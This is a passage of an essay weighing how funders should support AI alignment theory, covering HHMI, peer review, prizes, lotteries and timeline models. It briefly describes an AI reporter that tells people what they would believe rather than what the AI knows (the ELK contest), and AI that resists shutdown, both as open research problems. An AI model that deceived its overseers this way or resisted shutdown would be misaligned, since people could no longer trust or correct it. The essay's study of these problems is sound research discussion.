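The 20 theorists in the example succeeded or failed independently, but researchers in a small field often depend on the same assumption. In 2017, Dewey thought MIRI's theory had about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. If each of the 20 theorists has a 20% chance of success when the theory applies and none otherwise, each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that all 20 fail rises from 36% to 75%.

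A shared assumption doesn't reduce the expected benefit if every success is worth another $20 million. But if one success would solve the problem and further ones would add nothing, the expected benefit is $12.8 million with independent projects and only $4.9 million with projects that share the assumption. A fund that wants the advantages of a portfolio therefore needs theorists who disagree about what advanced AI will be like, not just more theorists.

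Average returns on research are little help in judging a field like agent foundations. Economists have usually estimated that research returns considerably more than other investments, but their averages cover very different subjects. Patents cite 31% of NIH grants, for example, but that figure could include one area where the share is 60% and another where it is 2%. Agent foundations is so small that its returns could be far above or below the average for science without anyone noticing.

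Medicine also filters out bad research in ways that alignment theory does not. Many specialists review proposals and try to build on the results, and companies risk their own money on the promising ones. In *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), Azoulay says it is hard to think of a biomedical innovation without a patent. If a definition from alignment theory someday helps engineers avoid a disaster, there may be no patent, and nobody may be able to tell that the disaster would otherwise have happened.

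Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is valid, as Rowlett notes, but not whether the result matters for AI. In a large field, researchers gradually show which ideas matter by using some and ignoring others. But in agent foundations, the same few people may write the papers, cite them and advise the funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, relied on referees from MIRI.

Defenders of speculative theory can reasonably argue that it costs little, so even a small chance of success can justify funding it. Scientific American observes that mathematicians are cheap, and recalls that the laser printer, which came out of Xerox PARC, earned enough to pay for all the laboratory's other projects many times over. Xerox PARC is a famous success chosen in hindsight, but the argument about cost doesn't depend on it. A $500,000 grant needs a 2.5% chance of a $20 million success to break even,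 whereas a $50,000 grant, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's average, needs only 0.25%. The argument is much weaker for a commitment as large as the $160 million for Resolution.

Another reply, from Garzella, is that the useful product of basic research is the researcher's expertise. For example, Watanabe needed Saito's expertise when developing singular learning theory, the mathematics that Timaeus uses to study neural networks. Saito, a mathematician who had worked on related questions for their own sake, defined one of the theory's central quantities. This is one more success story, but it illustrates a benefit that can remain even if the original project fails. That benefit is a reason to fund people with skills that others are likely to need, such as learning theorists and complexity theorists, over people whose knowledge is useful only if one agenda succeeds.

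A grantmaker writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues more directly for accepting poor evidence. The grantmaker says the possible benefit of preventing a global catastrophe is so large that it can more than make up for the lack of opportunities to learn and adjust. That is right if the chance of success is reasonably high, but a funder without those opportunities has trouble finding out whether it is.

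Alignment theory could also have a higher return than the average for science. When few people work on an important problem, newcomers may find valuable questions that are fairly easy to answer, whereas in medicine thousands of researchers have already looked for them. This argument was stronger in 2016, when MIRI was one of the few groups working on alignment, than it is now that funders are paying established mathematicians to join the field. It also assumes that the easy questions are worth answering, so funders still have to judge the theory itself.

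## Which ways of funding basic science suit alignment theory?

A funder that can't judge a theory may still be able to judge the theorist, or a small part of the problem. The main ways of funding science differ largely in what they ask a funder to judge:

| Method | What the funder judges | Who decides | When support ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long grant to a person | The person's record and promise | A panel of senior scientists | After a review, usually years later |
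| Project grant | A written plan | Expert reviewers, whose scores the funder usually averages | When the project ends |
| ARPA-style programme | What a project adds to a larger plan | One programme director | Whenever the director loses confidence |
| Prize | Finished work | Judges | On payment |
| Partial lottery | Whether a plan is good enough to enter | Reviewers, then chance | When the project ends |

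No funding method suits every kind of alignment theory. Project grants work well for questions that established academics can check. Theorists whose questions are still changing need longer support, but someone qualified has to choose them.

### Who could choose the people?

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never reach its target. Capecchi got the grant and put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results in time.

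In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether scientists take more of these risks when their funder tolerates failure. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American nonprofit that funds "people, not projects". HHMI usually appoints biologists for five years, renews most of them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for experiments the applicant planned in advance.

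The difficulty is that HHMI picks outstanding scientists, who might have done better than others under any funder. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993–95 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes for young biologists. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. For each scientist they estimated p, the chance that HHMI would appoint someone with that record, from facts such as NIH funding, career age and the number of widely cited papers from the scientist's own laboratory. They left out 49 people who had no real counterpart in the other group, and gave each remaining prize winner a weight proportional to

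p / (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of being appointed by HHMI counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance, so the comparison relied mostly on prize winners who resembled the scientists HHMI chose. In their preferred version, Azoulay and colleagues also compared the change in each group's output since before the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

By this measure, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and almost doubled the number among the most cited 1%. HHMI's scientists also published 35% more flops, papers that ranked below even their least cited earlier work. This is good evidence that they took more risks, because extra talent alone should have led to fewer flops. The case for HHMI's method is weaker on cost, because its scientists had generous budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues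 also could not rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people about to try something new.

The two groups of biologists began to diverge in their results only four to five years after the appointments. Most grants to alignment theorists end well before that, often within a year or two. A funder that compared the two groups after three years would have concluded that HHMI's patience made no difference.

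HHMI was patient, but it did not offer tenure. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, so about 39% of scientists would lose their place within two terms. A scientist's achievements made a clear difference only at the second review. HHMI's scientists also defended their work before an expert panel and met every year to discuss it with one another. The "sort of tenure" that Hubinger proposed at the Long-Term Future Fund came with much less scrutiny.

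HHMI let universities nominate a limited number of candidates, and its panel looked for at least one important paper written without the candidate's former supervisor. A funder could choose complexity theorists or learning theorists in much the same way. In agent foundations, the nominators and the judges would mostly be the same few people. One remedy would be to add theorists from neighbouring fields to the panel and appoint only people with at least one result that these outsiders admired, as Open Philanthropy's reviewer admired logical induction. At the $200,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund last paid Wentworth, ten five-year appointments would cost $10 million. Coefficient Giving has approved the same amount to start Tsimerman's institute, so large funders can afford this.

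### Do reviewers turn down the most original ideas?

Funders of project grants usually ask experts to score written proposals. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how experts do this. The experiment recruited 142 researchers at an American medical school to score 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Each researcher received 15 proposals at random, without the applicants' names.

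To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal standard keywords, about 12 on average. A proposal counted as more novel if more pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in an earlier paper. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel proposals did worse. Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own, and the closest reviewers scored a proposal about 1.1 points out of 10 lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws, and that they misjudge very new ideas by fitting them into what they already know. But nobody could observe how good the proposals were, so the most novel ones may have deserved their low scores.

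*Evaluating Novelty* (2017) similarly argues that panels selecting research and development projects give the most support to ideas of middling novelty. Averaging the scores adds to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer. The S-process avoids this by letting one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project.

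Reviewers can still tell good proposals from bad ones. According to Nintil's *Grant peer review*, the study with by far the largest sample is Danielle Li and Leila Agha's (2015), which followed more than 130,000 NIH grants made from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants from the same year and review committee, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and university. A score about 10 points worse on a 100-point scale was still associated with 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that such a grant was also 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent. So the reviewers learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

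Both findings could be true. Li and Agha could follow only the grants that the NIH had funded. If reviewers had already rejected the strangest proposals, their scores could still have predicted which of the remaining ones would do well. Citations can also understate the value of original work at first. Nesvisky (2016) describes research by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan in which highly novel papers had less impact than others at first and more later.

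Peer review suits the questions that UK AISI wrote for complexity theorists, because reviewers know the methods and UK AISI has already explained why an answer would matter. It suits agent foundations less well, because outside specialists can judge whether a theorem is hard to prove but often can't judge whether it is relevant to AI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy left the question of relevance to its own advisors.

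People often worry that insiders will be too kind to their own field. It is somewhat reassuring that the medical school's reviewers were hardest on the work closest to their own. But they didn't know whose proposals they were reading, and in a field as small as agent foundations, a reviewer could usually guess who wrote a proposal.

### What would a programme director stop?

ARIA and DARPA give individual directors much of the power that other funders give to panels. The model takes its name from ARPA, as DARPA was originally called. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, consider its main features to be a flexible organisation and directors with the authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They think it works best under three conditions:

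1. The research serves a definite mission.
2. The technology is at the start of its "S-curve", the usual pattern in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again.
3. Existing institutions are failing to develop good ideas that are already available.

ARIA's tools for checking proofs about software meet these conditions fairly well, now that AI can do much of the labour that held such proofs back. Agent foundations may meet the third condition, since universities and companies do little of it. But a director can't tell from a mission as broad as "make AI safe" which theorem to ask for next. It is also hard to place the field on an S-curve, because nobody can measure how well people understand agency in the way a director can measure how much software a tool verifies in a day.

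A director also needs grounds for stopping a project before anyone knows whether its theorem is true. The director might stop a debate theory project if there were evidence that few real arguments are stable, or a project that offers a new definition if no other team in the programme had used it after two years. A fair test is harder to think of for a lone theorist who isn't supplying results to another team. The director would have to rely on personal judgement, much as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did.

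ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that a fixed term, which ARIA can extend from three years to five, makes directors cut projects that aren't working. That makes sense for engineering, where a prototype can fail within months. But HHMI's approach took four or five years to show better results than the alternative, so a director with a three-year term could easily cancel a good theory for being slow. A successor may also have different priorities, so a theorist hired to help build gatekeepers for power grids might now be working for a programme that puts cybersecurity first.

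The evidence for the ARPA model is weaker than for HHMI's. Its admirers usually point to successes such as ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but such a list has the same bias as Rowlett's. Li and Agha's data offer some indirect support for giving officials discretion. About 1% of the grants they followed had very poor scores, and NIH officials had probably funded most of these as exceptions. On average, those grants did better than their scores suggested. However, the officials overruled reviewers only rarely, presumably when they had a strong reason, and they might do much worse if they chose every grant themselves.

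### Can a theoretical question be stated well enough for a prize?

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's nonprofit, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Suppose an AI predicts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. Its developers also train a "reporter", which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. An honest reporter would say what the AI knows, while a bad one would say what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ if a thief took the diamond and made the camera show it still in place. But they give the same answers in every case that people can check, so ordinary training can't distinguish them.

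Nobody had a solution, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for partial progress. It published a list of known counterexamples, imaginary situations in which a training method would produce the bad reporter. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, any method that survived the whole list would win at least $5,000, even if ARC could defeat it with a new counterexample. A new and sufficiently promising idea could win $50,000. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* encouraged people to enter on the grounds that they needed to make only a single move in a game, not solve an overwhelming problem.

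One winning idea was that developers could penalise a reporter for sudden changes in its answers. A thief might put a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. A viewer would notice if this took a full second, but not if it happened between two frames. So as the thief gets faster, a bad reporter suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", although the situation has hardly changed.

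ARC replied that the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would barely change the AI's internal state but could reverse the sentence's meaning. An honest reporter would then change its answers suddenly too, and the penalty could favour the bad reporter.

The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most used approaches it had already considered, and none won the top prize. ARC admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls", but it had stated the question well enough to judge one step towards an answer, and few theoretical agendas are stated that well. ARC later described a different problem, formalising the presumption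 of independence, as central to its approach to ELK. This presumption is roughly the practice of treating facts as unrelated until one finds a connection.

A major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start working on it, and 197 proposals is an impressive number by that standard. But some of the winners, including Abram Demski, James Payor and Holden Karnofsky, already had links to the field. ARC also gave David Dalrymple $5,000 for an earlier proposal.

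Prizes are cheap for the funder partly because the contestants take the risk of working unpaid. ARC paid out an average of about $1,400 per proposal. At Wentworth's rate of $200,000 a year, a week's work costs about $3,800. A theorist who spent a week on an entry and had an average chance of winning could therefore expect about a third of a week's pay. That may be fine for someone with a job and a spare week, but nobody could spend years on a theory on those terms.

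The AI Alignment Awards set vaguer questions: how to prevent goal misgeneralisation, and how to build an AI that doesn't resist shutdown. Open Philanthropy contributed $75,000. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* promised up to $100,000 for exceptional entries, but of the 118 submissions, seven won between $5,000 and $16,000 and five won $1,000 each (*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*). One of the seven larger prizes went to Thane Ruthenis, who had also won an ELK prize. When a commenter criticised the contest's vague grading, an organiser replied that problems like these were not yet defined well enough for precise criteria. That seems right, and it is a good reason to doubt that a prize was the best way to fund this work.

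An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, avoided the difficulty by setting no question and rewarding good work of any kind. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano explain in *From Announcement* that the first round, in late 2017, was so popular that the organisers paid out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. But entries fell from about 40 in that round to 10 in the fourth and last. The organisers mentioned the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

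The winners of the last round were well chosen. Slepnev's *Announcement* names Alex Turner's work on limiting side effects and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, which received $7,500 each. The Long-Term Future Fund began supporting Turner in 2019, the year after the round closed to entries. But the prize probably did little to produce *Embedded Agency*, because MIRI already employed Demski and Garrabrant.

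Prizes would work best for precise questions, such as UK AISI's question of whether the algorithm behind the debate theorem must take exponential time. A proof or a counterexample would settle it, and any good complexity theorist could check the answer. But it took a great deal of theory to make the question that precise, and someone had to fund that work in another way.

### When would a lottery help?

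In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder chooses among the rest at random. A funder with 100 proposals and money for 30 might accept the best ten outright, reject the worst 50, and draw 20 from the remaining 40.

Li and Agha's results give some support to using a lottery only for mid-ranked proposals. Among the NIH's best-rated grants, a 10-point difference in score meant about 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1%, enough to double the average. Among grants that scored between 20 and 30, the same difference meant only 0.0004 more. Reviewers could recognise an exceptional proposal, but among lower-rated grants their scores barely predicted which would produce a great success. The medical school's reviewers also disagreed so much that differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in their scores.

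In alignment theory, a lottery would protect unusual proposals that pass the first screening from referees who all share the same tastes. A lottery needs plenty of acceptable applications. The Alignment Project could have used one for the borderline cases on its shortlist, but agent foundations is probably too small a field to support one. Reviewers would also still have to decide which questions were relevant enough to enter the draw.

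A lottery would also help funders find out whether their grants achieve anything. Only luck would separate the winners from the losers, so the losers would serve as a comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues had to build their comparison group from prize winners, using statistical weights. But if 5% of theoretical projects succeed, 20 winners will produce one success on average, so a funder would have to repeat the draw many times to learn much.

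## Is theory still worth funding if advanced AI comes soon?

HHMI's patient funding of biologists took four or five years to show results, and a funder that expects transformative AI within five years can't count on theorists having that long. MIRI parted ways with its theorists largely for this reason.

### Why MIRI gave up its theorists

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to more engineering-heavy research. By December 2020, ten months after Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant, Soares thought the new programme had "largely failed". MIRI began to scale back its research but kept the agent foundations team at the same size.

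In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and communication. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. They had also seen how seriously the public and politicians took the risk after the release of ChatGPT, so an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development seemed less unlikely than before. In a poll a few months earlier, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. MIRI would still do some alignment research, but doubted that it would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time.

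Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a note to the same announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. She was defending theory for a conceptual payoff that regulators would use.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding (MIRI, 2024). MIRI expected to end that year with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, so lack of money doesn't explain the decision (MIRI, 2024). The theorists were less financially secure. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month, had applied for grants without success so far, and had opened a Patreon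 page for small donations.

Donors have been generous to the new MIRI. By late 2025 it had a governance team and about seven people working on communication, and was doing what MIRI (2025) called a small amount of technical alignment research. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) lists $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together, these exceed the total of Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI, though the announcement doesn't give Moskovitz's reasons.

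Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces that three former MIRI theorists, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, will work at Resolution with Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team, with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, so Moskovitz's fortune is helping to pay for both MIRI's campaign to stop the race to superintelligence and the theorists MIRI let go. Resolution decides which research to support, so this doesn't show that Coefficient Giving chose agent foundations.

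MIRI's change of mind is good evidence that the deadline is a serious problem, since its leaders had strong reasons to want the theory to succeed. It is less helpful to a funder choosing between theory and experiments, because Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the whole field of alignment, not just in their own part of it.

### What a deadline does to the value of a grant

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted that MIRI's theoretical research would help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. A simple model, with only illustrative inputs, shows how much the time until transformative AI matters.

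Suppose a theory needs three advances, one after another. Each year, transformative AI arrives with probability a. If it doesn't, theorists have a chance r of completing the advance they are working on. The chance that they complete it before AI arrives is

(1 − a)r / [a + (1 − a)r]

They have to do this three times, so the chance that the whole theory is ready in time is the cube of that number.

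At an r of 12%, the theory would take 25 years on average if AI never arrived. A $20 million grant raises r to 15% and cuts the average to 20 years. The funder thinks there is a 5% chance that a finished theory would be needed and developers would use it, and values that outcome at $10 billion.

| | AI in 5 years on average | AI in 20 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives in a given year | 20% | 5% |
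| Theory ready in time without the grant | 3.4% | 33.6% |
| Theory ready in time with the grant | 5.3% | 40.6% |
| Expected benefit of the grant | $9 million | $35 million |

With the shorter horizon, the theory is about ten times less likely to be ready in time, but the grant loses only about three-quarters of its value. This is because theorists would more often have finished without the money on the longer horizon.

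Funders don't know which horizon is right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering how likely each timeline is and how much good a given effort would do in it. If the two horizons in the table are equally likely, the grant is worth about $22 million, just enough to cover its cost. If the shorter one is 70% likely, the grant's value falls to $17 million, which is less than it costs.

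A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. If that counts as the deadline, the chance of reaching it is about 13% a year, and the grant would be worth $19 million, slightly less than it costs. The same commenter thought that people should concentrate on short timelines because they are more dangerous, which makes safety work more valuable. But in the model, even doubling the benefit on the five-year horizon would leave the grant worth slightly less than its cost.

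The option value defence usually concerns a smaller payment. Suppose the funder can keep a few theorists at work for five years, then use better evidence to decide whether to grant the $20 million. There is a one in five chance that the evidence will raise the probability that the theory is needed and used from 5% to 25%. Otherwise it will show that the theory is useless. Suppose also that the theory makes no progress during those five years, and that nobody could use the larger grant later without this small group.

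In the good case, the larger grant would bring a net gain of $26.5 million on the five-year horizon and $154 million on the 20-year one. But that case is only 20% likely, and it is no help if AI has already arrived. The chance that there is still time after five years is 33% on the shorter horizon and 77% on the longer one, so the option is worth

33% × 20% × $26.5 million ≈ $1.7 million

on the shorter horizon, and

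77% × 20% × $154 million ≈ $24 million

on the longer one.

So a funder that expects AI in about five years would lose money on the large grant but could sensibly pay up to $1.7 million to keep the small group going. This supports the option value defence only for modest sums. The shorter horizon also cuts the option's value by a factor of about 14, a much steeper drop than the grant's, because waiting for evidence uses up scarce time. If the same evidence were available after two years, the option would be worth $3.4 million. A funder that expects AI soon should therefore prefer theories whose assumptions can be tested early, such as whether real arguments are stable enough for debate.

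The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that success requires three separate advances. If one were enough, with the same average wait of 25 years, the chance of success on the five-year horizon would be 14% instead of 3.4%. A commenter on MIRI's announcement argued that conceptual work often seems to be making no progress until it suddenly succeeds, as when Einstein published special relativity after physicists had spent decades looking for the ether. The commenter also guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure proved little. But Einstein is another success chosen in hindsight, and he had decades of puzzling experiments to explain.

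### How AI that proves theorems changes the sum

In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed the result on his blog. It means that nobody can compute the permanent of a matrix with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although a very similar property, the determinant, is easy to compute.

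These results support Geoffrey Irving's case for Resolution. Irving said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI may speed up theory more than experiments because computers can check proofs, and models learn fastest when their answers can be checked automatically.

Suppose theorists spend half their time on proofs and half on choosing definitions and checking whether the results apply to real AI. If AI did all the proofs instantly, the work would go twice as fast. In the model, this would raise r from 12% to 24% and the chance of having the theory in time on the five-year horizon from 3.4% to 12%. If the $20 million grant still made everything a quarter faster, it would be worth $22 million instead of $9 million and would pay for itself.

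But the progress that makes proofs easier to produce may also bring transformative AI closer. If the average wait for it fell from five years to three, the gain would disappear and the grant would be worth $9 million again. AI progress therefore strengthens the case for theory only if it speeds up the theory more than it shortens the time left.

The half of the work that isn't proof may also be harder for AI to speed up. People had stated the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP precisely long before AI proved them, whereas much of agent foundations has no precise statement to prove. The five-and-ten problem, for example, concerns what would follow from a choice that the program logically can't make, so theorists must first decide what would count as a good answer. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubted that people could make many of these problems precise enough to solve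 without losing their relevance to AI, and a working mathematician in the discussion agreed.

Altair makes the related point in *Agent foundations* that axioms in ordinary mathematics don't have to describe anything real, but definitions in agent foundations have to fit real agents. Proof-checking software can't verify that they do. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further, arguing that the real purpose of mathematics is human understanding and that what machines now produce is the residue of that work. Human understanding also has practical value for safety, because an engineer who can't understand a theorem may not notice when a new system breaks one of its assumptions.

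In March 2026, theorists who had tried using AI for agent foundations reported in *AI for agent foundations etc* that models could combine known facts into a technical proof but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. The autumn's results suggest that the theorists greatly underestimated models' ability to write proofs. The results are weaker evidence against the claim about novel work, because the famous problems were already defined.

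If AI makes theorems easy to prove, good judges of which ones matter could even become scarcer. One mathematician has already used Claude and GPT to generate more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety. Suppose AI proves 1,000 theorems, ten of which matter, and a reviewer judges relevance correctly 90% of the time. The reviewer will pick nine of the ten that matter and 99 of the 990 that don't, so only one in 12 of the chosen theorems will matter.

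### Should funders cut theory, automate it or buy it more time?

Charbel-Raphaël, a safety researcher, wants less theoretical alignment research. In the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, he estimated that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, and said the time could go to experiments on current systems or to policy. In the model, the shorter horizon also cuts the chance of a finished theory by a factor of roughly ten. The value of another grant falls less, but his comparison is still fair because an experiment on current systems can be useful within months.

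Irving argues that theory is still worth funding because some experiments aren't possible yet. When current models debate each other, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, so nobody can observe what much stronger debaters would do over hundreds of turns. A theorist can at least model such a debate mathematically and look for ways it fails. Irving also says that AI companies do hardly any theory, so a funder who leaves it to them will get very little.

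Vladimir Nesov (2025) offered a different defence in the post that Charbel-Raphaël was answering. Nesov argued that a theory doesn't have to be finished before advanced AI arrives, because people can give even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda to AI systems and ask them to continue it. This would greatly relax the deadline in the model. One objection is that an AI able to finish an agenda might be able to write a better one. Nesov replies that people without an agenda of their own would have to rely more completely on the AI's judgement, which would be unwise on the question of whether AI is safe.

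This is an argument for funding people who can direct AI theorists, which is much of what Resolution plans to do. But in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the alignment researcher TsviBT doubted that anyone could point even human mathematicians at the parts of the problem that matter. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even with AI that isn't scheming, because mistakes of research taste can be very hard to catch. It hopes to catch more of them by gathering experts with good taste.

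Gillen leads a theory team, but he thinks agent foundations, like most safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important. Irving, who considers superintelligence most likely within two to three years, also wants AI companies to slow down now. In effect, both are working on theory for a future in which the world slows AI development.

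The model supports their priorities. An agreement that moved the average arrival of AI from five years to 20 would raise the chance of having the theory in time from 3.4% to 34%. On that measure alone, a $20 million policy campaign would do as much as the $20 million theory grant if it made such an agreement about six percentage points more likely. Policy and theory also help each other. The theory grant would be worth almost four times as much after the agreement, and theorists might strengthen the case for slowing down by finding obstacles to alignment. Resolution stayed independent of the AI companies partly so that it could speak out if it found only obstacles.

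Soares and Yudkowsky think people should instead use the extra time to find ways to make themselves more intelligent, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. David Manheim thinks theorists may get more time even without an agreement, because superintelligence could still be a long way off when the first roughly human-level AI appears.

A funder could also wait for better tools. Dalrymple did something like this when ARIA dropped its plan to pay for specialised AI. But if advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, there is only a 64% chance that it won't arrive during a two-year delay, so the delayed money would have to do more than one and a half times as much good as money spent now. That may be realistic for spending on computing power, since better models could make each dollar go much further. Resolution has a version of this plan. It set out to raise $100–150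 million at first, and at least ten times more if it can show that its methods work.

If advanced AI comes soon, funders will find it harder to justify waiting for new researchers to be trained. A mathematician who enters the field now may need years to learn which definitions are useful, and Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. It admits that recruiting experienced people may leave fewer opportunities for beginners elsewhere, so another funder would have to pay for their training.
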